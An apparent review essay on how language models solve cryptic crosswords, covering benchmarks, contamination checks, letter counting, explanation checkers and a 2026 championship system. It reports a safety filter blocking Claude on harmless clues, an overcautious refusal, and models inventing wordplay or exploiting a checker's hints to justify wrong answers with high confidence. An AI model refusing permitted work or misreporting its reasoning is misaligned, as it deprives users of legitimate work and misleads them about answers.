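Experienced solvers treat a clue's surface reading as a decoy. *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach* (Friedlander and Fine, 2016), a psychological study of crossword expertise, describes solving as a kind of code-cracking in which people search the clue for coded instructions. *The Penny Drops* (Friedlander and Fine, 2018) compares clues with jokes and with puzzles that give people a false idea of the problem. Solvers have to drop that idea before they can find the right one.

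One of their examples is "Scrub the cooker top and clean out (6)". The answer is CANCEL, which is a meaning of "scrub", as in scrubbing a plan. The "cooker top" is C, the first letter of "cooker", and "out" signals an anagram of C and CLEAN. The kitchen scene makes it hard to think of any meaning of "scrub" except cleaning.

This makes cryptic clues an odd test of situation modelling. Building a detailed model of the aluminium market doesn't help a reader reach LIMA, and a program could solve the clue without representing an investor or money. It does have to track a string of letters as AL becomes AMIL and then LIMA. One could call that string a tiny situation, rather like the board that Othello-GPT tracked, but a program can follow changes to a string without knowing how anything else in the world behaves.

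Some clues do depend on a real scene. In "Unaware of how developers work (2,3,4)", which Sadallah and colleagues use as an example, the answer is IN THE DARK. The solver has to stop thinking of software or property developers and picture people developing photographs in a darkroom. In other clues, the whole text is both definition and wordplay, so the surface reading is true of the answer. A benchmark score counts both kinds together with clues like the one for LIMA.

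Falling for the decoy is also hard to interpret. Andrews and Witteveen observed that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, often fixed on the surface meaning and rarely tried a new idea. The model may have represented the false scene, as people do. But "scrub", "cooker" and "clean" appear together so often in ordinary text that learned associations would lead to the same mistake.

Cryptic clues have one big advantage over jokes as a test, which is that an explanation of a clue has to account for the letters of the answer, and anyone can check whether it does. Judging an explanation of a joke is partly a matter of opinion. A right answer to a clue with a correct explanation is therefore good evidence that the model can set aside the most likely reading of a sentence and find the intended one.

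### Half a million clues

Attempts to solve clues by computer are much older than language models. In 1979 Williams and Woodhead tried to devise a formal language for describing clues. The best-known solver of the following decades, which Robin Deits published in 2015, uses hand-written rules to divide a clue into definition and wordplay. It does not use the surface reading, but looks for the most probable division in which the result of the wordplay is close in meaning to the definition, according to resources such as a thesaurus.

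The first large benchmark, *Cryptonite* (Efrat, Shaham and colleagues, 2021), contains 523,114 clues published in *The Times* and *The Telegraph* between 2000 and 2020. Efrat and colleagues wanted a test of ambiguity that even fluent speakers would find hard, because existing tests were easy for native speakers. They trained T5-Large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters, on about 470,000 of the clues and tested it on clues whose answers had not appeared in training. The model solved 7.6%, while Deits's rule-based solver solved 8.6%.

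T5 and the rule-based solver both did better on "quick" clues, which *The Times* writes for beginners. T5 solved 12.8% of the quick clues and 3.4% of the newspaper's harder ones. When the systems were not given the length of the answer, T5's accuracy fell to 4.9% and the rule-based solver's to 3.6%.

Their most useful experiment changed how the data were divided. When they assigned clues to training and testing at random, T5's score rose from 7.6% to 56.2%, while the rule-based solver stayed at 8.4%. Crosswords reuse answers, and clues to the same answer are often paraphrases of one another. The more often an answer had appeared in training, the more likely T5 was to solve a new clue to it. A researcher who used only the random division might have concluded that a language model could solve most cryptic clues.

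Josh Rozner, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald published a set of 142,000 clues from *The Guardian* in the same year. They thought that separating the training and test answers was still too lenient, because a model trained on clues to ORANGE has an advantage on clues to ORANGES. They therefore kept all answers with the same first two letters together, so that ORANGE, ORANGES and ORANGERY would all go into the training set or all into the test set.

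The table gives the percentage scores that Sadallah and colleagues compiled or measured for the *Guardian* clues in 2024. Mistral 7B is a small open model, and ChatGPT was the strongest model they tried.

| | Random division | First two letters kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Deits's rules | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| T5, trained on clues | 16.3 | 1.1 |
| T5, trained on simpler tasks first | 21.8 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on clues | 13.0 | 1.2 |
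| Mistral 7B, ten examples in the prompt | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The stricter division made almost no difference to the systems that had not trained on the collection, but it nearly eliminated the gains from training on it. T5 and Mistral had evidently learned which answers go with which phrases, but very little about how to solve a clue.

However, the strict division may be slightly unfair to models trained on clues. A model trained on many answers, none of which begins with LI, could learn to avoid words like LIMA. This might explain why Mistral scored lower after training on clues (1.2%) than when it was given ten examples instead (4.6%).

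### ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

Sadallah and colleagues published their results in March 2024. The 9.5% in the table was ChatGPT's best score. Given only instructions, the two open models they tested, Mistral and Meta's LLaMA 2, solved less than 1% of clues and gave answers of the wrong length at least 74% of the time. One of them answered "in the dark about it all" to the clue about developers. The researchers trimmed such answers to the right length before marking them, so untidy output alone doesn't explain the low scores.

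They also tried to teach the models the wordplay operations by replacing the random examples in the prompt with clues that shared a type of indicator with the clue to be solved, such as other anagrams for an anagram clue. This should have helped if a model could work out the operation from examples and apply it, but it made practically no difference. Mistral scored 4.4% with either ten random examples or ten matching ones, so there is no sign that it recognised the type of wordplay and used it.

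Three months later, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* that GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.7% of clues on the strict *Guardian* set and 23.5% on Cryptonite, with five examples in the prompt and no special training. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority answer of three attempts raised the *Guardian* score to 20.9%. The same model solved 41.2% of ordinary *New York Times* clues.

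In a real puzzle, answers that cross each other share letters, so Saha and colleagues also gave the models some of the letters in each answer. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the *Guardian* clues rose to 33.7% with a quarter of the letters, 52.9% with half and 76.3% with 70%. Sadallah and colleagues had reached 27.0% with 70% of the letters, using a version of Mistral that they had trained on clues.

A solver with 70% of the letters hardly needs the wordplay, so the rise to 76.3% after years of scores below 10% is less impressive than it looks. If the solver of the LIMA clue has L?MA, few words fit apart from LIMA and LAMA, and only LIMA is a capital. The solver also gets more letters than a real grid would give. In the *Times* grids that Chatterjee examined, crossing words supply only 50 to 60% of the letters in any answer.

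The 18.7% is more impressive in one respect, because Saha and colleagues checked whether memory could account for it. They collected *Guardian* clues published after 20 May 2024, later than the training data of any model in the study, and excluded clues whose answers appeared in the older collections. GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.5% on the new clues. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 12.5% on the new clues and 10.8% on the old ones, and Llama 3 scored 5.5% and 6.4%. Contamination therefore does not explain the scores on the new clues.

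In the same check, scores depended heavily on who set the puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.6% on new clues from another publisher, Lovatts, more than three times its score on new *Guardian* clues.

### Right answers and good reasons

GPT-4 Turbo could have got many of these clues right by guessing a word that fitted the definition and the length. To find out how it got its answers, Saha and colleagues asked it for written reasoning on 100 of the new Lovatts clues. They checked each piece of reasoning for factual or logical errors, such as an anagram that didn't work.

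The model got 65 of the 100 clues right, and the researchers found no error in its reasoning for 48 of those 65. They therefore reported that 74% of its correct answers had sound reasoning. With so few clues, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 83%. These were the easy clues, and nobody marked the model's reasoning on the *Guardian* clues, most of which it got wrong.

The researchers found no error in the reasoning behind 13 of the 35 wrong answers. A correct explanation of a cryptic clue should lead to only one answer, so a wrong answer with flawless reasoning should be almost impossible. The researchers probably counted some explanations as "sound" that contained nothing false but did not prove the answer, and some of the 48 may be among them.

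Even so, 48 sound explanations of new clues are hard to attribute to learned associations between definitions and answers. GPT-4 Turbo must often have found the boundary between definition and wordplay, recognised an indicator and carried out the operation. This is an advance on T5, which mostly matched new clues to answers from its training data.

Andrews and Witteveen give a less favourable account of a later model. GPT-4o solved 27.6% of a sample of Cryptonite clues, but they report that commercial models often reached the right answer through reasoning that made no sense, though they don't count these cases. They suspect that the models had memorized some clues along with their answers. A model that guessed from the definition would also give nonsensical reasoning, because it would have to invent wordplay for a word it had already chosen. The two studies are compatible if models could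 work through many easy clues and mostly guessed at hard ones.

Andrews and Witteveen's own system produced an example of invented wordplay. It asks one small language model for 20 possible answers and a second model for ten explanations of each. A third model rewrites every explanation as a short computer program, which another program checks line by line. For "Wader woman has on", the system's most frequent suggestion was EGRET, a five-letter wading bird. One explanation was that "woman has" gives EG and "on" gives RET. The system had found an answer that fit the definition, "wader", and then made up wordplay to suit it. For HERON, the correct answer, the explanation was HER plus ON.

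The full system solved 32.5% of 200 Cryptonite clues, a little more than GPT-4o's score on a larger sample. But taking the most frequent of the 20 guesses, with no explanation, solved 25.5%. The check also has weak points, because it sometimes has to rely on a language model to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. When Chatterjee tested a published checker of this kind without letting it fall back on the most frequent guess, it solved 14% of 200 clues, half as many as the most frequent guess alone.

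### Counting letters

Much of the wordplay in a cryptic clue depends on spelling, which tokenization hides from a language model. Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers to *Guardian* clues had the wrong number of letters 26.2% of the time. Some of these were close in meaning to the right answer, such as LECTURER for PROFESSOR or NANNA for GRANNY. Of the wrong answers that were close in meaning, 46.4% had the wrong length.

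To test whether models could count letters, Saha and colleagues gave them 1,000 common words, 1,000 fairly rare ones and 1,000 very rare ones, and asked how long each was. Every model did worse on rarer words. Most did much worse on random strings of letters than on words. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, counted 86.0% of the words correctly but 62.1% of the strings. The researchers suggest that models learn word lengths from text that mentions them, such as websites that list words by length, and have no general method of counting.

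That explanation works less well for the best model. GPT-4 Turbo counted the letters correctly in 99.8% of the words and 98.8% of the random strings, yet more than a quarter of its answers to clues were the wrong length. If it could count the letters of PROFESSOR when asked, the trouble with LECTURER was probably that it gave a synonym without checking its length. A solver who had worked through the wordplay would hardly need to count, because the wordplay supplies the letters. Near misses like this suggest that the model often found the definition and ignored the rest of the clue.

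*LLM The Genius Paradox* (late 2024) tested spelling without crosswords. It used 500 words and asked, among other things, how many times a letter occurs in a word and whether "raw" is part of "strawberry". The last question is a hidden-word clue without the definition or the decoy, and both open and commercial models had trouble with the tests. GPT-4 Turbo also struggled with hidden words in real clues. On the combined *Guardian* and Cryptonite clues, it solved only 33.7% of those that contained the answer with its letters in the right order. People can find ACCOST by reading along the letters of "tobacco store", but the model probably receives the two words as separate units, and neither contains the answer.

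Researchers disagree about why models miscount. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them. The rarity of the word hardly mattered, and errors increased with the number of letters that occurred more than once. This seems to contradict Saha and colleagues, although the two tests differ. A model could report a word's length from memory, while counting the r's in "strawberry" requires keeping a tally.

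Either way, models could often overcome the problem by writing out the letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models answered "2" when asked how many times r occurs in "strawberry". ChatGPT answered correctly if it first listed the letters and then counted the r's. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered correctly without such prompting, but took about 22 seconds.

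A model's success with anagrams could therefore depend heavily on whether it had room to spell out the letters. When Saha and colleagues sorted the same clues by type, GPT-4 Turbo solved 25.0% of the anagrams, slightly more than its average of 21.1%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 did worse on anagrams than on clues in general. Andrews and Witteveen found language models so unreliable at judging whether two strings were anagrams that they used ordinary code instead.

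### What the low scores seemed to prove

In 2021, Efrat and colleagues took the 7.6% as a sign that the task was hard, and proposed Cryptonite as a way to measure how well future models resolve ambiguity. In 2024, Sadallah and colleagues concluded that language models were still far below human level, comparing ChatGPT's 9.5% with 99% for expert solvers and 74% for self-described amateurs.

Experts and regular amateurs are a demanding comparison because they have practised. Sadallah and colleagues note that there are no official figures for the average person. A fluent English speaker who has never learned that "raised" can mean "write it backwards" would presumably solve very few clues, but that wouldn't show that they don't understand English. Likewise, the low scores of 2021 to 2024 are not evidence that models failed to understand ordinary sentences. A model could fail a clue because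 it didn't know the conventions, couldn't access the letters, faced an obscure definition or stuck to the surface reading, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish these causes.

Saha and colleagues were far more optimistic about similar results. GPT-4 Turbo failed on about four *Guardian* clues in five, but its score was twice the previous best, and tests on new clues had ruled out memorization. Saha and colleagues predicted that language models could soon outperform humans at cryptic crosswords, as Chatterjee's system did at a championship in London in October 2026.

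## The 2026 Times Crossword Championship

The *Times* Crossword Championship, which began in 1970, ranks accuracy above speed, so a competitor who misses one clue finishes below everyone with a perfect score. A wrong or empty square makes every clue that passes through it count as wrong. At the 2026 event in London on 10 October, 60 of the 113 entrants got all 90 clues right in the three qualifying puzzles. Five people reached the Final, a single puzzle of 30 clues. Three of them made a mistake, including the fastest, who took 8 minutes 9 seconds. Liam Hughes won with a perfect grid in 10 minutes 5 seconds.

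The organisers also let Chatterjee, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, enter DARMOK outside the official standings. The system is named after a *Star Trek* episode about a people who speak in allusions. It correctly solved all 210 clues in the seven championship puzzles and completed the Final in 6 minutes 52 seconds. In the earlier rounds it worked on three puzzles at once, but it beat every human competitor even with its three times added together. On a test set of 463 clues, DARMOK solved 99.6%, while Chatterjee's 2025 system solved 82.1%.

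### How DARMOK fills a grid

DARMOK is a program that puts questions to several companies' language models and decides which of their answers to keep. It works in rounds:

1. It sends every clue separately, with no letters filled in, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model returns a definition, an explanation of the wordplay, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.
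2. It enters an answer in the grid if Gemini proposed it or if two models agree on it. An answer that only Claude proposed has to wait until it shares a letter with a crossing answer that DARMOK accepted in an earlier round.
3. If two answers put different letters in the same square, the one with more support stays. If they have equal support, DARMOK removes both.
4. It sends out the unsolved clues again with the letters known so far, such as P?U?E?I?E. If no more than 100 dictionary words fit the letters, it adds a list of them. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, joins in at this point, and its answers need the same support as Claude's.
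5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works on the whole puzzle from a single prompt. DARMOK uses Astra's answers only for clues that are still open, and fills any remaining gaps from word lists.

Most of the system's parts add little accuracy when all the models are working. Chatterjee removed parts one at a time and ran the system on the 463 test clues. It solved 13 fewer without step 4, and no other removal made much difference. Removing both Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol did not lower the score. The extra models are there in case one fails, which happened in the Final. Google's service slowed down seconds after the start, and Gemini ran out of time on 23 of the 30 clues in the first round. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied 13 of the final answers without Gemini, and Astra supplied four.

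### One prompt for the whole puzzle

Astra had finished a perfect grid of its own after 5 minutes 38 seconds, 74 seconds before DARMOK did, and would have beaten every human finalist without the rest of the system. After the championship, Chatterjee gave six models each of the seven puzzles three times, with one whole puzzle per prompt, for a total of 21 attempts and 630 clues per model.

| | Perfect grids (of 21) | Clues right | Wrong answers | Blanks | Median time |
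|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 4m 32s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 570 | 0 | 60 | 14m 54s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 509 | 1 | 120 | 8m 54s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 450 | 0 | 180 | 4m 33s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 471 | 12 | 147 | 8m 30s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 488 | 89 | 53 | 4m 00s |

The blanks in the second to fourth rows all come from puzzles for which the model returned no answers at all. Claude lost two puzzles because a safety filter stopped it. Chatterjee suspects that the filter was triggered by words such as "executed", "shot" and "drug", which are harmless in a clue but may look alarming when 30 clues arrive together. If he is right, the filter reacted to the surface reading of the clues. GPT-5.6 Sol ran past a 30-minute limit three times and hit a server error once. On six attempts, Gemini 4 Argon kept returning to one or two difficult clues and reached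 its limit of 32,768 tokens without writing down any of the answers it already had. With twice the limit, it got 268 of 270 clues right on the three hardest puzzles.

The four strongest models almost never gave a wrong answer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oldest of the six, gave 89. DARMOK could still rely on Gemini because it gave the model one clue at a time, and in that setting Gemini usually ran out of time when it was stuck instead of answering wrongly.

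Astra's perfect record covers only seven different puzzles, and three attempts at one puzzle are not independent. By Chatterjee's calculation, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%. Astra was also slower on *Mephisto*, a harder Sunday puzzle full of rare words. It finished before the rest of DARMOK in only 3 of 20 runs. In most other runs, DARMOK completed the puzzle first and shut Astra down, so those runs don't show how accurate Astra would have been.

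### What the models could have remembered

DARMOK's daily record is a larger test than the championship. Between 19 May and 9 October 2026 it attempted 132 of the daily *Times* puzzles, 126 of them on the morning of publication. All were published after the training data of every model it used, which ends on 30 April at the latest. It got 3,844 of 3,876 clues right (99.17%), left 27 blank and gave five wrong answers. Over the last 43 puzzles, after Chatterjee had stopped changing the system, it got 1,259 of 1,261 right.

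These results rule out the simplest kind of contamination, in which a model has already seen the clue with its solution. The models don't seem to have had much of an advantage on older puzzles either. Of the 16 puzzles in the test set, 13 appeared before Claude's training data ends and three appeared after. On single clues with no letters, Claude scored 78.5% on the older group and 83.9% on the newer one. Gemini's training data ends before any of the 16 appeared, and its score rose by about the same amount, from 69.4% to 75.9%. The three newer puzzles were probably a little easier, and Claude shows no sign of having remembered the others.

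A new clue can still use familiar conventions. The models have certainly read that "note" can give MI and "raised" can mean "write it backwards". Chatterjee found that removing the instructions on how cryptic clues work from the prompt made no detectable difference, so the models evidently didn't need them. Knowing these conventions doesn't undermine the result, because human experts rely on them too.

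Recurring answers, which inflated T5's score on randomly divided clues in 2021, are more of a problem. Chatterjee doesn't report separate scores for new answers and those that had appeared before. DARMOK consults a list of past *Times* answers in a late round, but that round settled only 6 of the last 1,261 clues. The models' own memory of common answers could matter more than the list.

Many answers in *Mephisto*, which takes its vocabulary from *The Chambers Dictionary*, must be rare in any collection of clues. DARMOK still got 350 of 360 clues right (97.2%), although Chatterjee had not adapted it to these puzzles, so it can't have relied much on having met the answers often. But familiarity did affect some of its mistakes. In one clue the wordplay spells out HALL, O and A, which gives HALLOA, but DARMOK entered HOLLOA, the more usual spelling. In another it entered CARDAMOM where the wordplay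 gives CARDAMUM. In both cases no other answer crosses the square with the disputed letter.

### Do the answers come from the wordplay?

A solver with enough crossing letters can skip the wordplay, and the letters do help the models. On the test set, Gemini solved 63.6% of clues with more than 100 possible dictionary words and 96.6% of clues with 100 or fewer. It solved 56.3% with one known letter, 74.8% with two and 93.6% with three. Each group contains different clues, and the models also received the list of possible words when it was short, so the letters alone may not explain the whole gain. When the list was short, picking the word that best matched the definition would often be enough.

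But DARMOK didn't need letters for most clues. Over the last 43 daily puzzles, it settled 74.9% of the clues in the first round, before it had any letters, and all 944 of those answers were right. In the test on single clues, Gemini answered 71.7% within the 90-second limit, and 98.5% of those answers were correct. Many words usually fit a definition and a length, so guesses from the definition alone could hardly be right that often.

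Some clues allow a closer check because only the wordplay determines which of two spellings is correct. One is "Make poor value bandages more expensive in A&E (9)", which seems to be about a hospital. PRIZE, meaning to value, "bandages" or wraps around UP ("more expensive") inside A and E, giving PAUPERIZE. PAUPERISE means the same thing, and no crossing word passes through the square with the Z, so only "value" determines the spelling, since British English spells that verb PRIZE. DARMOK ran this puzzle three times and got the Z twice. In the third run, Claude treated PRISE as a variant of PRIZE, which made the wordplay fit PAUPERISE.

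The most instructive mistake is on "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)". The answer is REDEPOSIT, an anagram of ROPES TIED, with "tight", in the sense of drunk, as the signal to mix up the letters. In June, both of the main models proposed REPOSITED. That is also an anagram of ROPES TIED, and since "put" can be a past tense, it half fits the definition as well. According to Efrat and colleagues, a cryptic clue has only one possible answer even outside the grid, but here the wordplay allows two and the definition has to decide. The models had found the right letters and the right operation, and used all nine letters correctly. They went wrong on the meaning of an ordinary English phrase, which is the opposite of what one would expect from systems that match definitions and ignore the wordplay. (An early version of DARMOK made things worse by changing single squares when crossing answers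 disagreed, which left the non-word REDOPISET in the grid. That is why the final version only removes whole words.)

Gemini 4 Argon's only two wrong answers were to the same clue, "Setting last of puzzles put out by Times in competition (7)". The answer is CONTEXT, a setting. It is formed from CONTEST, a competition, by replacing S, the last letter of "puzzles", with X, the multiplication sign or "times". The model worked out both the word CONTEST and the change from S to X, but then answered CONTEST, the word that goes with competitions and puzzles.

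Asking for an explanation also changed the results. Chatterjee compared his full prompt with a minimal one that asked only for an answer and a confidence score. With the full prompt, Gemini answered 332 of the 463 test clues and got five wrong. With the minimal prompt, it answered 385 and got 38 wrong. Claude's accuracy on the clues it answered fell only from 95.0% to 93.0%. Chatterjee concludes that having to explain the wordplay reduces guessing. A model that hasn't found an explanation keeps searching until its time runs out. So Gemini often has a plausible guess before it has worked out the clue, and will give it if the prompt doesn't ask for an explanation.

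However, the models don't seem to find the answer by writing the explanation. Putting the answer before the explanation made no detectable difference, so the solving presumably happens in the hidden reasoning before the output. Chatterjee also didn't mark the explanations, so a right answer with an explanation from DARMOK is weaker evidence than the explanations that Saha and colleagues checked by hand and found sound in 2024.

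Both routes to an answer appear in the Final. The answer to "Apparently bright high tech warning light went out (5)" is AIRED, from AI plus RED, with "went out" meaning "was broadcast". Claude proposed ALERT, with a confidence of 82, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed TIRED. Neither fits the wordplay. For "Faint but persistent echo, winding along gorges? (8)", Claude suggested HANGOVER, a fairly good guess if the first four words are the definition. The answer is SNEAKING, in which SNAKING ("winding along") swallows an E. DARMOK kept these guesses out of the grid because it requires a score of at least 85 from Claude. Claude's scores were generally informative. Over the last 43 puzzles, its answers were right 99.5% of the time when it gave a score of 90 or more, and 48.4% when the score was in the seventies.

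Gemini's confidence scores are much less useful, since they almost always indicate near certainty. Chatterjee let it think for up to three minutes on clues it had failed to solve in 90 seconds. Only 21 of the 55 answers that took the extra time were right, though Gemini's typical confidence in them was 99. The most plausible interpretation of these results is that the models usually solve a clue by parsing it, and that when they can't, some produce a word that fits the definition and report just as much confidence in it.

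### A program that checks explanations

A computer can test more directly whether an answer follows from the wordplay by checking each step. Andrews and Witteveen (2024), in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, tested an early version of the checker behind their 2025 system. For the clue "arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)" and the answer CAMERA, a small language model suggests that "arrived" gives CAME and "artist" gives RA, for Royal Academy. A version of Gemini then writes a short program containing four claims: CAME is a synonym of "arrived", RA is an abbreviation for "artist", CAME and RA together spell CAMERA, and a camera is an optical device. The checker tests the claims and returns a hint when one fails, and Gemini can rewrite the program up to five times.

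A test of whether the checker could distinguish right answers from wrong ones used 100 clues, each with a rival answer of the right length that was close in meaning to the definition. For "rudeness about son's computer language (4)", the right answer is LISP, with LIP ("rudeness") around S ("son"), and the rival was RUDE. The program written for RUDE contained the step that RUD and ASS together spell RUDE, and the checker rejected it. Over all 100 clues, the right answer was easier to support in 38 to 42% of cases, depending on the measure, and the rival in 3 to 6%. The rest were ties.

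That is a real but weak preference for right answers. Andrews and Witteveen list several weaknesses in the checker. It didn't require an explanation to use every important word in the clue, and it passed a program made up entirely of comments, because the program made no claims that could fail. They also predicted that the checker would do worse if it had to choose among many answers instead of two.

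In the 2025 system, the checker alone solved 14.0% of the 200 clues whose results Chatterjee looked up, while choosing the most frequent guess solved 28.0%. Combining the two also solved 28.0%, although the combination had helped on a different 200 clues.

Chatterjee then tried the checker with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five pairs of clues and answers. The checker rejected all five, though two were right. One was "Finally snap in rage, so agitated (2,5)". Gemini correctly explained that the last letter of "snap", RAGE and SO together form an anagram of GO SPARE. The checker rejected this explanation partly because its fixed list of operations didn't include taking the last letter of a word.

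In another pair, the clue was "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)" and the correct answer was EBRO, but the checker received ERNE. Gemini derived ER by reversing RE (Royal Engineers) for "soldiers", and took NE from "a position". The checker rejected "position" as a meaning of NE, and its error message listed some accepted meanings, including north-east. Gemini's next attempt used "North-East", which does not appear in the clue. The checker accepted that claim and rejected the program only because it broke a formatting rule.

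Five pairs are very few, but they make the 14.0% easier to interpret. The checker can reject a sound explanation because the setter used a device that its designers left out, and a capable model can use the checker's hints to justify a wrong answer. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how often language models reason from the wordplay. Explanations in general also call for caution, since a model can write a neat one for almost any word. Chatterjee abandoned the checker and relied on agreement between models instead.

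### Second thoughts

Solving a cryptic clue nearly always means dropping one's first reading of it, so a model's written reasoning might be expected to show the change. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in answers to cryptic clues, maths problems and sliding-block puzzles. They trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on clues from Cryptonite and collected 83,200 of its answers to 130 computer-generated clues over the course of training. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning in each answer contained a real change of approach, which a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" might signal.

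Only 1.2% of the answers to clues contained a change of approach. Those answers were right 20.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the others, but after allowing for some clues being easier than others, the difference shrank to about three points and could easily be chance. In another comparison in the same paper, also covering 83,200 answers, those with a change of approach scored 6.2 points lower. On maths, changes of approach were more clearly associated with wrong answers. Telling the model to reconsider raised its maths score from 32.2% to 40.6%, but its score on clues only from 9.7% to 10.2%.

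The study's conclusion that these moments are rare and seldom help has little bearing on the models that solved the championship puzzles. Even after training, the small model solved only 13 of the 130 clues, up from 10, so it had hardly any chance to show a useful change of mind. The method also misses any change that the model doesn't put into words. Chatterjee's timings suggest that larger models differ in how reliable their late answers are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were mostly wrong, but in one sample, 11 of the 12 answers that took Claude between 90 and 150 seconds were right.

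### Puzzles with looser rules

The *Times* holds its setters to strict conventions. Models do much worse on puzzles by amateurs, who have more freedom. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles and mark the correct solution. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 28.3%. On the 44 puzzles that users had labelled as wordplay, the same three scored 85.7%, 61.4% and 15.9%.

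One puzzle that only GPT-6.1 Sol solved resembles a cryptic clue in verse. Its lines describe parts of a word and then the whole word. One line is "My suffix is quite unlit", and another describes a middle part that "shows what's done". The answer is INFINITE, which ends in NITE and contains FINI, French for "finished". Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Unlimited", which fits the meaning of the whole word but none of the parts, the same sort of mistake as HANGOVER.

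All nine models failed 17 of the puzzles, three of which users had labelled as cryptic clues. Unlike championship clues, puzzles on the website have no crossing letters, and two of the three also involve a hidden message or a pattern to discover, which a solver can't look up in any list of conventions. These differences may explain the contrast with the perfect scores at the championship. Some of the 17 may also have more than one right answer. One is about something that is "gone before you know it" and yet goes on and on. The accepted answer is "Pi/pie", but the two best models both answered "Time", which many people would call right.

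The dates of the puzzles give a less clear result than DARMOK's daily record. All nine models scored lower on the 56 puzzles from May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, as one would expect if they remembered older puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. But xAI's Grok 4.7 fell the most, from 56.5% to 32.0%, even though its training data runs to June 2026 and so covers the newer puzzles as well. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether memory or harder recent puzzles explains the drop.

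### Clues that need a scene

The best models of late 2026 can do what Efrat and colleagues built Cryptonite to measure. They can set aside the most natural reading of a sentence, find an unmarked boundary within it, and rearrange letters that tokenization hides from them. Word association alone can't easily account for this, because setters choose words whose usual associations lead to the wrong answer. A solver relying on those associations would have linked "bandages" with "A&E" in the hospital clue and stopped there.

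But most clues mainly require manipulating letters, so a solver could fill the grid perfectly whether it represents every scene in the clues in rich detail or represents none of them.

A minority of clues depend on something outside the letters, and *DARMOK* doesn't report separate scores for them. In the Final, three of the five human finalists missed "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)". The trap is a SNARE. The answer runs down the grid, so the E is at the bottom, and removing its lowest bar turns it into an F. This gives SNARF, which means to wolf down. Claude found the answer without any crossing letters, and the other two models agreed in the next round. This may show visual imagination, but a model could also have learned from text that an F is an E without the bottom stroke.

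DARMOK got only two of the 463 test clues wrong. Both come from very hard puzzles and rely on indirect ways of speaking, though two clues are too few to prove anything. In one, the definition is "rather like Peter or Roger?", which alludes to two fictional rabbits, and the answer is RABBITY. Two models answered RABBETS, a term from carpentry. The other clue is "Pet? You shouldn't have one (4)". DARMOK had the letters T?M? and entered TOMB. The answer is TAME, made of TA, British slang for "thanks", and ME. To get from "You shouldn't have" to "thanks", a solver has to imagine someone who has just received a present.

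## Implied answers in conversation

People make inferences like the one from "You shouldn't have" to "thanks" all day. The best-known account of how they do this is by the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to follow four maxims. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. When someone openly breaks a maxim, listeners assume there is a reason and look for it, which leads them to the implied meaning, or implicature.

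*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) has a short example. One person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves". On Grice's account, a listener gets from the reply to "no" in roughly these steps:

1. Work out what the words mean. The speaker had gloves on.
2. Notice that the reply is neither a yes nor a no. On its face it is a remark about clothing, which seems to break the maxim of Relation.
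3. Assume that the speaker is cooperating all the same, so the gloves must have something to do with the fingerprints.
4. Find the connection. Bare fingers leave prints, gloves cover the fingers, and the speaker had them on whenever it mattered.
5. Conclude that the speaker meant "no" and expected the listener to see it.

Step 4 requires knowledge of the situation. The listener needs general knowledge about gloves, but also has to fill in when the speaker wore them and what the speaker touched, because the speaker doesn't say. If the speaker adds, "but I took them off to open the safe", the implied "no" disappears, although the speaker hasn't contradicted anything. Linguists call this cancelling an implicature.

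A language model could interpret "I wore gloves" as "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" without reasoning that gloves prevent prints. Gloves and fingerprints often appear together in crime stories, usually because somebody left no prints, so the model could be relying on an association between the words. One way to tell the difference would be to keep the reply and change the question to "Did you dress for the snow?", where "I wore gloves" means yes.

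### A yes-or-no test

Ruis and colleagues took 600 exchanges from a public collection in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers "I have to work". They wrote each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. They had no access to probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked those two models to answer yes or no.

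Guessing scores 50%, while the five people who answered each item averaged 86.2%. Some of their errors came from replies with more than one reasonable interpretation, and some from wrong labels in the collection. The researchers looked for words that would give the answer away and found none.

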